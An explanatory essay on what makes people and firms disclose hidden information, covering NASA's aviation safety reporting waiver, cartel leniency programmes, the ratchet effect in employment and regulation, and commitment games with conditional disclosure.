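In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end the waiver but keep reports anonymous. According to Eisenbraun, Bond argued that the waiver let violators escape and weakened deterrence. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," Bond said. During 1976 and 1977, the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but the waiver had prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation.

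The waiver was much broader then. A single report protected everyone involved in an incident, and the FAA stopped investigating once it learned that somebody had filed one. A careless pilot could escape punishment because a controller had reported him.

Bond's critics disputed how much enforcement had suffered. Congressman John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, found that about 28% of the lost cases had failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. He blamed the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40%. John Winant, who chaired the system's advisory committee, cited a sample of about 3,300 queries from the FAA in 1978. Only 175 matched a report, and 21 of those concerned deliberate acts or other violations that the waiver didn't cover. The FAA apparently didn't know that its own rules allowed it to pursue those 21.

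The critics also answered that punishment is the wrong response to an honest error. Frank Munley, a safety consultant for a consumer group, argued that investigating the causes of human error would do more for safety than punishing people regardless of their intent. A pilot who mishears an altitude hasn't chosen to, so the threat of a fine won't prevent the mistake. He also already has a strong reason to be careful, since he would probably be in any crash he caused. But punishment might deter someone from knowingly risking other people's lives, so the original rules let the FAA punish recklessness and gross negligence if it had evidence from another source.

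This distinction answers much of Bond's objection, but it is hard to draw in practice. Suppose a pilot chooses not to check for closed airspace and flies into it by accident. The present waiver covers violations that are "inadvertent and not deliberate", so his protection depends on whether the FAA gives more weight to the accident or to his choice not to check. Some pilots might prepare less carefully if the FAA always excused such violations, but if it never did, pilots with innocent explanations might worry that it would find fault with their preparation too.

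Bond and the advisory committee eventually compromised. From July 1979, the waiver protected only people who could prove they had filed their own report, and the FAA could finish its investigation and record a violation. Anyone with an earlier violation on record lost the waiver. A careless pilot can still escape a penalty under these terms, but if the FAA records the violation and he commits another within five years, it can suspend his licence. Under the compromise, the ban on using reports also became part of federal regulations. Reynard thought keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system.

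### How many people report

*NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early summary of results, gave the number of reports in the system's first quarter. The later figures below come from Eisenbraun's *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), NASA's briefing, and the aviation news outlet AIN (2025).

| Period | Reports received |
|---|---|
| First three months of operation, 1976 | 1,464 |
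| Late 1970s | about 5,500 a year |
| 1997 | about 32,000 a year |
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |
| 2025, up to the summer | about 11,000 a month |

By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports. It received 8,846 in February 2026, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots.

One early report came from a pilot flying to Las Vegas on a moonless night. A controller gave him a heading and told him he could descend to 3,500 feet. Worried about the mountains, he asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning it was 4,800 feet. After landing, he found out that he had been responsible for avoiding the ground, even though a controller was directing him. The TWA crew had died in 1974 after a similar misunderstanding about altitude. NASA had already received another report like the pilot's, so it told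 the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas.

Such cases show that the reports reveal real hazards, but we can't tell from the totals whether flying has become safer. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA welcomed the rise in 2023 as a good sign. More reports could also mean more flights, more mistakes or easier paperwork, and airlines can now send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems. A fall is just as hard to interpret. When reports to airline and charter programmes overseen by the Air Charter Safety Foundation declined in 2025, the foundation said that safety might have improved or that fewer employees might be taking part.

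People also choose whether to report. According to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, pilots often file to get the waiver, which matters most to those who think the FAA may find out anyway. NASA may therefore receive fewer reports of mistakes that nobody else could have noticed. Some reports describe other people's mistakes. Reynard wrote that more than 70% of the first 297,000 reports contained human errors, and that most people were frank about their own. But Bond had told Congress that observers or third parties reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error.

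### Whether the protection made the difference

Nobody ran the system with and without protection at the same time, so the best evidence comes from changes in the rules. Eisenbraun cited congressional testimony that near-collision reports fell dramatically after the FAA withdrew its earlier immunity. The testimony came from industry representatives who wanted to keep the waiver, and Eisenbraun's account misdates the withdrawal. He put it about a year after the programme began, but the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1970) extended the immunity to the end of 1971, the programme's fourth year.

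The move to NASA is a better test, because the FAA offered immunity both before and after it. According to the testimony Eisenbraun cited, reports rose about tenfold. That conflicts with the claim that the FAA's programme had received no reports, but in both accounts pilots were much more willing to write to NASA. Some of the increase may have occurred because aviation organisations, which had opposed the FAA's programme, agreed to recommend the new one to their members.

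After the FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, reports rose nearly sixfold by 1997, although supporters of the old terms had feared that people would stop reporting. The new terms may have added to the count, since each person involved in an incident now had to file separately to be protected. But the system survived a weaker waiver, while the FAA's earlier programme had failed despite offering immunity. This fits Reynard's view that keeping reports out of the FAA's hands matters more than waiving the penalty.

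Many airlines also run their own programmes, in which the protection works differently. Corporate Compliance Insights described a committee with members from the FAA, the employer and the union or other staff representatives. If all of them agree to accept a report, the FAA generally takes no action against the reporter. If they reject it, the reporter may face punishment. If an airline suspended such a programme and later restored it, researchers could compare how often the same pilots, doing the same work, reported mistakes with and without protection. This would show whether protection makes pilots report more, but it would take much longer to show whether it prevents accidents.

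NASA counts health care among the fields that have followed its example, but a hospital can't simply copy the rules. NASA's system excludes accidents, and a near miss usually injures nobody, so a pilot who reports one has little reason to fear a lawsuit. In a hospital, many of the mistakes most worth knowing about have already harmed a patient. A promise not to discipline the nurse who reports one doesn't stop the patient from suing, and keeping the nurse's name secret may deprive the patient of an explanation.

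## Cartel members who confess for leniency

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to fix prices or share out customers instead of competing. Unlike a pilot who misreads his altimeter, its members know they are breaking the law, and they hide it. Their customers see only high prices, which can have innocent causes. Competition authorities therefore struggle to prove that a cartel exists unless one of its members tells them.

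Many authorities run leniency programmes to get cartel members to talk. The first firm to confess and hand over evidence escapes the fine, while the others pay it. The US Justice Department has had such a programme since 1978, but firms rarely used it until the department made it more generous in August 1993. Since then, a qualifying firm that confesses before any investigation begins gets immunity automatically, and its executives also escape prosecution if they cooperate. A firm can sometimes still qualify after an investigation has started.

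The EU introduced a leniency programme in 1996 and Spain did in 2008. Borrell, García and colleagues (2024), in *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability*, counted 104 EU cartel cases up to 2018 that fell under the programme, and 75 of them began with a leniency application. Of the 27 cases in Spain, 23 did.

### Why each firm fears the other's confession

Suppose two cement makers have been fixing prices. If the authority convicts them, each pays a fine of 100. If neither confesses, the authority has a 20% chance of catching them, and each expects to make a further 40 from the cartel. Each therefore expects to gain 40 − 20 = 20 if both keep quiet.

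Without leniency, a firm that confessed would get both itself and its partner fined 100, so neither would confess. If the authority instead spares the first firm to confess, and both rush to do so, each has an even chance of avoiding the fine.

| | Partner keeps quiet | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps quiet | gains 20 | loses 100 |
| Firm confesses | 0 | loses 50 on average |

A firm that is sure its partner will keep quiet still does best to keep quiet itself. But if it thinks the chance that its partner will confess is above 2/7 (about 29%), it should confess too, because keeping quiet gains it 20 if the partner also keeps quiet and costs it 50 if the partner confesses. The partner is making the same calculation, so each firm must also consider how much the other suspects it. A rumour that one of them has hired a criminal lawyer may be enough to make both confess.

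If an investigation raises the chance of conviction to 50%, keeping quiet together costs each firm 10 on average, while confessing alone costs nothing. Each should now confess even if it trusts its partner completely. Both then lose 50 on average instead of 10. In this example, that happens whenever the chance of conviction exceeds 40%.

In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard Powers Delivers Remarks*, Powers said that the Justice Department had prosecuted top executives whose employers missed leniency by days or even hours.

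For the authority to benefit, each firm must therefore expect it to keep its promise, as the employee must expect his manager to, and must also doubt that its partner will stay loyal.

### Whether mercy encourages the offence

Motta and Polo, in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution*, recognised that reduced fines give firms a reason to break up a cartel but may also encourage collusion by lowering its expected cost. The second effect arises because firms can predict leniency before they join a cartel, not only when they are deciding whether to confess.

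A law that spares everyone who confesses can fail to deter offences. For example, a factory acting alone can save 15 by dumping waste in a river. The fine is 100 and the chance of detection is 20%, so the expected penalty is 20 and the factory doesn't dump. If confessing removed the fine, the factory could dump the waste, report itself and keep the 15.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that an authority can induce confessions without weakening deterrence by fining those who report themselves about as much as they would expect to lose by keeping quiet. With these numbers, that fine is slightly under 20.

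Suppose it charges 19. A factory that has dumped waste expects to lose 20 if it hides the dumping and 19 if it reports it, so it reports. A factory still deciding whether to dump now compares its savings with 19 instead of 20. The one that would save 15 is still deterred, and the lower charge changes the decision only for factories that would save between 19 and 20.

In general, let *s* be the fine for a caught offender, *p* the chance of catching him, and *r* the charge for reporting. An offender who cares only about his average loss reports if *r* is no more than *ps*. He offends if his gain is at least the smaller of *r* and *ps*. If the authority sets *r* equal to *ps*, the same people offend as without the offer, but they all report it.

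The authority also saves money. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 factories dump waste. Without self-reporting, inspectors have to examine 200 factories to keep the chance of detection at 20%. If the 300 report themselves, the inspectors need to examine only 20% of the remaining 700, or 140. The inspections have to continue, since factories report themselves only because they fear being inspected.

Self-reporting has other advantages in this model. People who dislike risk would rather lose 20 for certain than take a one in five chance of losing 100, so the authority can charge them somewhat more than 20 and they will still report. Where the threatened penalty includes prison, offenders who report may pay only a fine. The threat of prison still deters, but the state imprisons fewer people.

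The right discount depends on how likely the authority is to catch the offender anyway. If that chance is 20%, he should get about 80 off the fine of 100. If the police already have enough evidence to make conviction 90% likely, he should get only about 10 off. Kaplow and Shavell thought actual discounts were often too small to make reporting worthwhile.

Even a well-chosen charge won't get everyone to confess. A factory owner who dumps waste at night, far from any road, may know that their own chance of detection is only 5%. They expect to lose 5 by keeping quiet, so they will not pay 19 to confess. Others underestimate the penalty or don't realise that what they did was illegal.

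Kaplow and Shavell suggested that employers might likewise treat staff who admit to theft or drug use more leniently than those they catch.

### What full immunity adds and what it risks

Charging the first firm 19 would deter better than letting it off entirely. One reason competition authorities grant full immunity anyway is that a cartel is still making money when a member considers confessing, whereas the factory has already dumped its waste. The cement maker that confesses gives up a further 40 in profit, so a charge equal to its expected fine is too high to get it to confess. If it trusts its partner completely, even full immunity isn't enough.

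The authority therefore has to rely on the firms' distrust of each other, and full immunity reduces how much distrust is needed. If the first firm to confess had to pay 19, each cement maker would confess only if it thought the other was more than 49% likely to do so. With full immunity, that threshold falls to 29%.

Full immunity also weakens deterrence less in a cartel than with a lone factory, because only one member can have it. If both cement makers expect a race to confess, each has an even chance of paying 100, an expected fine of 50. Without leniency, the expected fine would be 20. A firm that foresees the race therefore has more reason to stay out of the cartel than it would without leniency.

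This depends on the firms being unsure who will confess first. A firm that is confident of confessing first expects no fine, so it can take part for years, keep its profits, and turn in the others when the cartel starts to fail. Leniency for latecomers also weakens the deterrent. If the second firm to confess pays only half the fine, the expected fine in a race drops from 50 to 25, and if the authority spares both firms, it drops to zero. Leniency can deter cartels or encourage them, depending on how many members can benefit and whether they can predict who will.

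Letting a guilty firm keep its profits while its partners are punished may also seem unjust, especially if that firm talked the others into joining the cartel. The 1993 US policy denied immunity to a firm that had coerced others or had clearly been the leader. This rule is fairer, but it could make a cartel more stable, since the other members would know that the leader had less to gain by confessing.

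### What cartel cases show

Researchers cannot judge a leniency programme by counting cartels before and after it starts, because nobody knows how many go undetected. If an authority convicts more cartels, it may have become better at finding them, or firms may have formed more of them because they expected leniency.

In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) dealt with this by predicting how the number of discoveries would change over time and comparing his predictions with every US cartel charge from 1985 to 2005. According to Borrell and colleagues, he found that discoveries peaked after the new leniency policy and then fell back to their earlier level.

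The later fall in discoveries could mean that fewer cartels were left to find. Suppose there are 100 cartels and the authority has a 10% chance of finding each one in a year, so it finds about 10. Leniency raises that chance to 20%, so it finds about 20. If discoveries later return to 10 while the chance stays at 20%, only about 50 cartels are left. Miller concluded that his statistical tests were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. But the authority might instead have cleared a backlog of old cartels and then gone back to finding them at the old rate. A before-and-after comparison in one country also can't easily separate the effect of leniency from the effects of other changes in those years.

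The evidence from Europe was less encouraging at first. Borrell and colleagues cited a study by Brenner, also published in 2009, which found no increase in the number or duration of cartels detected after the EU introduced its first programme. This may be because the programme left firms unsure how much leniency they would get until the case was over. The EU did not begin to promise full immunity at the outset until 2002.

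Borrell and colleagues had a better comparison, because the EU and Spain introduced their programmes twelve years apart. They studied how long detected cartels had lasted in 243 cases, 151 from the EU and 92 from Spain, using cases that leniency could not yet have affected as a control group. If a programme works, the weakest cartels should collapse at once, undetected, so the cartels the authority finds soon afterwards should be the more stable, older ones. Later, cartels should break up sooner because members can no longer trust each other.

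The results fit that pattern. The average duration of detected cartels roughly doubled soon after a programme began and roughly halved in the long run. Fines rose, even after the discounts for confessing. There was weak evidence that investigations took longer, perhaps because confessions gave officials more material to review.

This is good evidence that leniency destabilises the cartels that authorities eventually find. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether leniency further stabilises the most stable cartels, which nobody has detected. Officials busy with confessions may also start fewer investigations of their own. Firms would then have less to fear from keeping quiet, and fewer would confess.

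### Cartels in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can see every cartel, including those that no authority would have found. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, had 390 people in Stockholm and Rome act as firms. They played in pairs, repeatedly choosing prices from 0 to 12. If both charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points. If both charged 9, each earned 180. But if one charged 7 while the other charged 9, the first earned 296 and the second earned 20.

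Before choosing prices, the two players could agree to discuss them, which counted as forming a cartel. They could break any agreement they reached. Where cartels were illegal, the authority had a 10% chance of detecting one in each period, and the fine was 200 points for each member. Players could report their cartel secretly while choosing a price, or openly after seeing what the other had charged.

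Each player took part under one of four sets of rules. In one version, cartels were legal. In another, a player who reported the cartel still paid the full fine. Under leniency, a player who reported alone paid nothing, and if both reported at once, each paid half the fine. In the last version, a player who reported alone also received the other's fine as a reward.

| Rules | Share of periods with a cartel | Average price | Average price within cartels |
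|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels legal | 96.1% | 4.92 | 4.97 |
| Fines only | 58.3% | 5.35 | 6.14 |
| Fines and leniency | 26.4% | 4.85 | 7.02 |
| Fines and rewards | 23.0% | 3.97 | 5.34 |

Leniency more than halved the number of periods with a cartel compared with fines alone. This is strong evidence against the simple form of the objection, because these players knew about the leniency before they decided whether to collude. But customers benefited much less than the fall in cartels suggests. The average price was lower than with fines alone but about the same as when cartels were legal.

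The prospect of a confession stopped many cartels from forming, but those that did form under leniency kept their prices high. When players undercut their partners, they secretly reported the cartel at the same time in 70% of cases. After that, the pair rarely colluded again, and prices stayed low. Bigoni and colleagues thought that players foresaw this and kept to their agreements to avoid it.

Reporting also served as a threat when there was no leniency. Under fines alone, a player who reported the cartel had to pay 200 himself, yet 29% of players who had been cheated reported it. When the researchers removed the option of reporting in a further test in Rome, the average cartel price fell from 5.03 to 3.55, so fear of being reported had apparently kept some members from cheating. Even players who met a new partner in every period sometimes paid to report a cheat, so protecting future profits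 was not their only motive.

Rewards produced the lowest prices. Players still formed cartels, mostly to collect the reward for reporting each other, and they reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the first period. No pair thought of taking turns to collect the reward, which would have cancelled out their fines, but real firms, with lawyers and more at stake, might well think of it.

The researchers also tried excluding the ringleader from leniency. This deterred as many cartels as before, but prices rose. They considered the result only preliminary because their design didn't suit the question.

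The players mostly stood in for large companies, in simplified markets where the fine did not grow with the cartel's profits. A computer program applied the leniency rules, so the players never had to wonder whether the authority would keep its word. A real firm has to trust prosecutors who will still be deciding what to do after they read its confession.

### Stolt-Nielsen

Stolt-Nielsen, which shipped chemicals by sea, discovered how risky confessing for leniency can be. In 2002 its general counsel learned that the company had been dividing up customers with its competitors. The company applied to the Justice Department for leniency, and in January 2003 the department agreed not to prosecute it in return for its cooperation. The agreement relied on the company's assurance that it had acted promptly and effectively to end its part in the cartel after discovering it.

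Stolt-Nielsen handed over its evidence, and two competitors, Odfjell and Jo Tankers, pleaded guilty and paid more than $60 million in fines between them. In March 2004 the department withdrew its promise, saying the company had kept colluding for months after its general counsel discovered the cartel and so had never met the condition.

The company went to court to stop the department from charging it. A federal judge in Philadelphia ruled in its favour in January 2005, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in March 2006. The appeals court held that judges could not block the charges in advance, although the company could use the agreement as a defence once charged. The department charged Stolt-Nielsen that September. In November 2007 another judge held that the company had kept its side of the agreement and dismissed the case. The department did not appeal.

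The department could reasonably say that it had enforced a condition, and that a firm which lies about having left a cartel shouldn't get immunity. But it raised the issue after it had received the firm's confession and used it against others. By then, the department had little more to gain by sparing the firm. An authority that interprets its own conditions has room to change its mind, and a firm's lawyers have to consider that before they advise the firm to confess.

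Suppose each cement maker thinks there is a 10% chance that the authority will withdraw its promise after hearing the confession. Confessing alone would then cost a firm 10 on average instead of nothing. Each firm would confess only if it thought its partner was more than 40% likely to do so, up from 29%.

The courts eventually enforced the promise, but only after the company had spent years in litigation and faced criminal charges. The decision therefore protects a firm from conviction much better than from the harm a prosecution does to its business. The department also has reason to protect its reputation with firms that might confess later.

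In November 2008 the department published a new model leniency letter and a long set of answers to common questions. In them it clarified what a firm must do, when it counts as having discovered the cartel, and that it has to prove it is eligible. The department said it would warn a firm before withdrawing leniency and give it a chance to respond, but the firm had to agree not to challenge the withdrawal in court until it had been charged. These changes made the conditions more predictable but didn't give firms a faster way to enforce the promise of leniency.

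In April 2022 the department added a requirement to report promptly after discovering the cartel. This discourages firms from waiting to see whether anyone else will confess. But a firm that has spent months investigating its own staff may now fear that it is too late, and it must also predict how the department will interpret "promptly".

### Damages that the authority cannot waive

Even an authority that always keeps its word can promise only what is in its power. Customers who paid too much can sue the members of a cartel, including the one that confessed, and its confession may help them prove their case. In the United States, they can normally claim three times their loss.

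Suppose the cement makers each overcharged their customers by 20 and would owe 60 in damages if the cartel were exposed. A firm that confesses will almost certainly have to pay these damages, while one that keeps quiet has a good chance of avoiding them. Each firm would now confess only if it thought its partner was more than 58% likely to confess, twice the threshold without damages.

Congress responded to this problem in 2004. A firm that receives leniency and cooperates with the customers who sue it can limit its liability to their actual losses on its own sales, while the other members remain liable for triple damages. In the example, the first firm to confess then owes 20 instead of 60, and the threshold falls back to 29%. The law encourages firms to confess first both by reducing what the first one owes and by keeping the others' liability high. Under a 2014 directive, EU countries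 also limit what a firm with immunity owes to the other members' customers, though it must still compensate its own.

A firm that operates worldwide may have to confess to several authorities and face claims in several countries. None of these authorities can protect it from all the claims its confession may bring, and the firm can't easily estimate their total before it decides whether to confess.

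It is uncertain whether this has led fewer firms to confess. CPI Chronicle's *Letter from the Editor* (2019) described an evolving debate about a perceived decline in leniency applications. The growth of damages claims in Europe is a plausible cause, but applications could also fall because there are fewer cartels or because firms think the authorities have become less likely to catch them. It is harder to say whether the decline continued into 2025 and 2026, partly because the Justice Department keeps applications confidential. A better test than counting applications would be to compare similar firms that faced the same fines and chance of detection but different damages. Researchers could also repeat the laboratory experiment with a payment to customers that a confession does not cancel.

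## Workers and firms that hide what they can do

People also hide things they have no reason to be ashamed of. If a worker shows that she can make twenty chairs a week, her employer may start to expect twenty for little more than he used to pay for ten. If a water company cuts its costs, the regulator may lower the price it can charge. Both therefore have reason to look less capable than they are.

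Economists call it the ratchet effect when someone holds back now because a good performance would bring harder terms later. The effect was familiar in centrally planned economies. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole wrote in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that planners typically revised a firm's incentive scheme based on its past performance. Workers on piece rates have had the same worry. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1985) quoted a 1978 account by Katz and Kahn of a traditional belief among workers that management will not keep paying high rates to people who earn much more than the standard. Katz and Kahn thought the belief had some basis in fact.

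### A worker with two years to go

Suppose an employer can ask each worker for a standard quota or a high one. One worker in four is fast and the rest are slow, but only the worker knows which she is. In money, the output and the effort are worth the following each year:

| | Standard quota | High quota |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the output to the employer | 10 | 15 |
| Cost of the effort to a fast worker | 1 | 3 |
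| Cost of the effort to a slow worker | 6 | 12 |

The employer makes an offer each year, and a worker who refuses it leaves and gets 0. If the employer knew which workers were fast, he would pay slow workers 6 for the standard quota and earn 4 from each. He would pay fast workers 3 for the high quota and earn 12 from each.

Since he doesn't know which workers are fast, he could pay everyone 6 for the standard quota. He would then earn 4 from every worker, and a fast worker would gain 5, because the work costs her only 1. She will accept the high quota only if it leaves her at least as well off, so he has to pay her 8 for it. If the job lasted a single year, he would offer a choice between the standard quota at 6 and the high quota at 8. Fast workers would take the high quota (he could add a penny to make them prefer it), and he would earn 7 from each of them instead of 4. Slow workers would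 lose 4 by taking it, so they would keep the standard one.

Now suppose the job lasts two years. If the employer could commit to offering the same choice in both years, he would earn 14 from each fast worker. If he can't, he will know after the first year who is fast, and in the second he will offer those workers only 3 for the high quota. A fast worker who foresees this will not reveal herself for 8 in the first year. She needs 13, because by revealing herself she gives up the 5 she could gain in the second year by staying hidden.

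But at a wage of 13, the slow workers want the high quota too. It costs them 12, so they can gain 1 and quit before the second year. Raising the standard wage doesn't help, because a fast worker always needs at least 7 more for the high quota than for the standard one, and any wage gap above 6 attracts the slow workers.

The fast workers therefore work at the standard quota in the first year. In the second, they have no later year to fear, so the employer can safely offer the choice. He earns 4 + 7 = 11 from each of them, 3 less than if he could have bound himself. Each fast worker gains 5 a year in either case, so only the employer loses from being free to use what he learns. If the job lasted ten years, each fast worker would hide her speed for nine, and he would lose 27 on her.

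### Why asking for the truth stops working

A family of results called the revelation principle implies that an employer who can bind himself gains nothing from using a more elaborate scheme than asking his workers how fast they are. In place of any other scheme, he can ask each worker which kind she is and promise her the work and pay that kind would have ended up with under that scheme. If a fast worker could gain by calling herself slow, she could already have gained under the old scheme by behaving as a slow worker does. So nobody has a reason to lie, and the employer does as well as before.

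He still has to pay for the truth, in the example by leaving the fast worker her 5 a year. The principle means only that he loses nothing by asking directly, so long as he uses the answer as he promised.

Laffont and Tirole modeled a firm that carries out one project a year for a regulator, who pays the cost plus a fee. The cost is lower if the firm is naturally efficient or if its manager works hard, and the regulator sees only the cost. They found that a regulator who can bind himself for two years should promise the same terms in both, whatever he learns in the first. If the terms differed between years, he would do better to offer their average in both, because a manager who works very hard one year and slacks the next suffers more than one who works steadily.

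Without that promise, and with firms whose efficiency can take any value within a range, Laffont and Tirole proved that no first-year terms can make every firm reveal its true efficiency. If some terms did, the regulator would know each firm's efficiency exactly in the second year and leave it no profit. A firm could then let its costs rise slightly in the first year and pass for one that is slightly less efficient. Because it was already choosing its best level of effort, it would lose almost nothing from a small change. For instance, if understating its efficiency by *d* loses the firm *d*², understating it by 0.1 loses 0.01, while the profit it keeps the next year is about 0.1.

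If the regulator tried to stop this by rewarding low costs more steeply in the first year, less efficient firms would strain to look efficient, collect the reward and quit, just as the slow workers did when the high quota paid 13.

The regulator can sometimes sort firms into broad groups by setting cost targets far enough apart. If he is already fairly sure how efficient the firm is, sorting helps little, and the best simple scheme sets one target for everybody. Under a single target, the most efficient firms make little effort, and the least efficient work harder than they would if the regulator knew everything. In one case that Laffont and Tirole solved, average effort in the first year was no lower than under a binding two-year contract. The ratchet effect can therefore do harm by shifting effort to the wrong firms, even when average effort does not fall.

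They said a regulator might be unable to bind himself because one administration usually cannot bind the next, and because a contract cannot describe tasks and technologies that nobody has yet thought of.

Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, found a replacement for the revelation principle that works when the person asking can commit only for the current period. The worker truthfully reports her type to a mechanism, such as a trusted clerk or a piece of software, rather than to the employer. The mechanism sets this year's terms and gives the employer only the probability that she is fast. Doval and Skreta proved that schemes of this form can achieve every result that any other scheme could. The employer therefore also chooses how much he will learn, knowing that he will later use the information in whatever way suits him then.

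Suppose in the example that the clerk gives the employer a list of 50 workers, of whom 20 are fast and 30 are slow. With one year left, the employer could offer everyone on the list only the high quota at 3. The slow workers would leave, and he would earn 20 × 12 = 240 from the rest. If he offered the usual choice instead, he would earn 20 × 7 + 30 × 4 = 260. He therefore leaves the fast workers their 5, even though he has promised nothing. Offering only the high quota would earn him more only if more than four in nine of the people on the list were fast. He can still use the list in other ways, such as deciding whom to consider first for training. NASA does something similar when it warns the FAA of a hazard without naming the pilot.

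### When another employer is hiring

The employer in the example can hold down a fast worker's pay because she has nowhere else to go. A rival who has seen how fast she works would pay up to 15 for the high quota, and her employer would have to match him. Showing her speed would then raise her pay. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025), in *Turning the Ratchet*, credit Kanemoto and MacLeod (1992) with pointing out that competition for experienced workers can help firms keep their promises.

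Charness, Kuhn and Villeval tested the idea in an experiment in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011). They modelled firms and workers who deal with each other over several periods, where the worker knows something about herself that the firm does not. They observed substantial ratchet effects when there was no competitive labour market, but the effects almost disappeared when there was one.

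People hide their ability when the incentives favour hiding, and they mostly stop when the incentives change. How far this applies to real workplaces depends on whether rival employers can observe a worker's output and could use her skill. A worker who is fast only on her employer's own machines cannot take that speed to another firm, much as the water company cannot take its low costs to another regulator.

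### Keeping promises to keep others talking

Ekmekci and colleagues studied an employer who has no rivals and cannot commit to anything beyond the current year. He has very many workers, and they all see how he treats each of them. If he breaks his promise to one, the workers who have not yet revealed that they are fast never will.

Suppose that in the example one more fast worker comes forward every year, and that everyone values next year's money at 95% of this year's. A fast worker who stayed hidden forever would gain 5 a year, which is worth 100 today, so the employer must give her at least that much to reveal herself. He prefers to pay it early, because the more he promises for later years, the more he could gain by breaking his promise. He can pay at most 12 a year for the high quota without tempting slow workers to accept it for a year and then quit. At that pay, she gains 9 a year,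 and after about 16 years her gains are worth 100 in today's money. From then on, he pays her 3 a year, which leaves her no gain.

At any time, then, about 16 workers are still being rewarded, and the employer is tempted to cut them all to 3. Cutting them today rather than a year from now saves him at most 16 × 9 = 144. But the next fast worker would see this and hide her speed. If he waits, she will reveal it, and once he makes the cut she will be worth 12 a year to him instead of 4. That extra 8 a year, starting next year, is worth 152 today, so he does better to wait. He faces the same comparison every year, so he never breaks his promise.

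For players who are patient enough, Ekmekci and colleagues reduced this comparison to a single condition. Fast workers reveal themselves if

*G* > *L* × ln(*h*/(*h* − *s*))

Here *G* is what the employer gains each year from knowing that a worker is fast, which is 12 − 4 = 8. *L* is what he gives up each year by rewarding her instead of exploiting her, which is 12 − 3 = 9. The effort a fast worker saves compared with a slow one is *h* = 9 at the quota he uses for rewards and *s* = 5 at the standard quota. The logarithm, about 0.81, is the discounted length of the reward period. The right-hand side is therefore about 7.3, and the condition holds.

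The employer may use any reward quota at or above the one that is best for a fast worker. Every fast worker eventually comes forward if the condition holds for at least one of these quotas, and nobody ever does if the inequality is reversed for all of them. The result also assumes that fast workers are not too common. In the example, they must make up less than a third of the workforce, since otherwise the employer might do better to ignore the slow workers.

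Fast workers reveal themselves more readily when they differ a lot from slow ones. In one of the paper's calculations, a slow worker needs 3 units of effort to produce each unit of output. Fast workers reveal themselves if they need 2, but not if they need 2.5. With a bigger difference, a fast worker gains more by hiding, but the value of knowing that she is fast rises faster than that gain.

They also have to come forward a few at a time. If there were a last group, the employer would have nothing to lose once it had come forward, and he would stop rewarding anyone. The last group would foresee this and stay silent, which would make the group before it the last, and so on back to the first. For the same reason, the scheme fails completely with a fixed and finite set of workers who are patient enough. Ekmekci and colleagues answered that real firms keep hiring new people. If newcomers replace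 departing workers quickly enough, revelation is possible even where the condition fails, because the employer has less time to exploit each worker he knows about and always has more to learn.

Under this arrangement, an employer has an unexpected reason to want his workers to tell each other how he has treated them. If they couldn't, he would have no reason to keep his word to any of them, and they would know it. Cartel members can likewise read in the court record how the Justice Department treated Stolt-Nielsen.

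The scheme is vulnerable because workers may not be able to tell whether the employer has broken a promise. A fast worker's pay falls after some years even when he has kept every promise, so her colleagues need to know what he promised her as well as what she now earns. Without that knowledge, they may mistake a planned fall for a betrayal and stop disclosing what they can do. He could also pass off a betrayal as a planned fall, and then the threat of their silence would no longer restrain him.

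Ekmekci and colleagues pointed to jobs in which pay rises and then falls. Consultants earn well for setting up a company's computer systems and less for maintaining them, and the cast of *The Simpsons* accepted a large pay cut in 2011. These cases fit the theory but are weak tests of it, since maintenance may be easier work and the studio wanted to cut costs. Ekmekci and colleagues also warn against taking the prediction at face value, because workers who become more productive with age may never see their pay fall. A better test would be whether staff who hide their abilities keep hiding them for longer in firms where they have seen a colleague lose a promised reward.

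### Disclosing only to those who have bound themselves

Some disclosures happen only once, with nobody else waiting to disclose later. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, asked what would be possible if each side, before revealing anything, could inspect how the other will decide. Their main example is a war, though they had in mind computer programs acting on people's behalf.

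Two countries dispute territory. The first offers a split, and if the second refuses, they fight. The first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers less than a strong opponent would accept, and a strong opponent goes to war even though both countries would have preferred a deal that reflected the opponent's strength.

The second country could invite inspectors to see its army. Being able to prove such things is often enough to get them disclosed. The strongest have a reason to show their strength, so anyone who doesn't looks weaker, which gives the next strongest a reason to show theirs, and so on. But here the inspectors would also discover which of two places is badly defended. Suppose the first country would gain 1 by attacking the weak place and lose 2 by attacking the other. If it has to guess, an attack loses 0.5 on average,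 so it does not attack. If it learns which place is weak, it attacks there. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

DiGiovanni and Clifton gave each side a device that sets what that side reveals and how it acts, both of which can depend on the other side's device. The second country could use a device that admits the inspectors only if the first country's device makes that country leave the weak place alone and offer the agreed split.

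Their theorem shows that such devices can achieve a result in equilibrium if and only if it meets two requirements. Some joint plan of action must produce it, and each player, whatever its private information, must get at least as much as it could secure if all the others joined to punish it while keeping their own information from it. Efficient results that meet the second requirement, such as peace in the example, can therefore always be achieved. The devices share all their information and follow the plan. If one player submits a different device, the other devices keep sharing information among themselves but give that player none and punish it.

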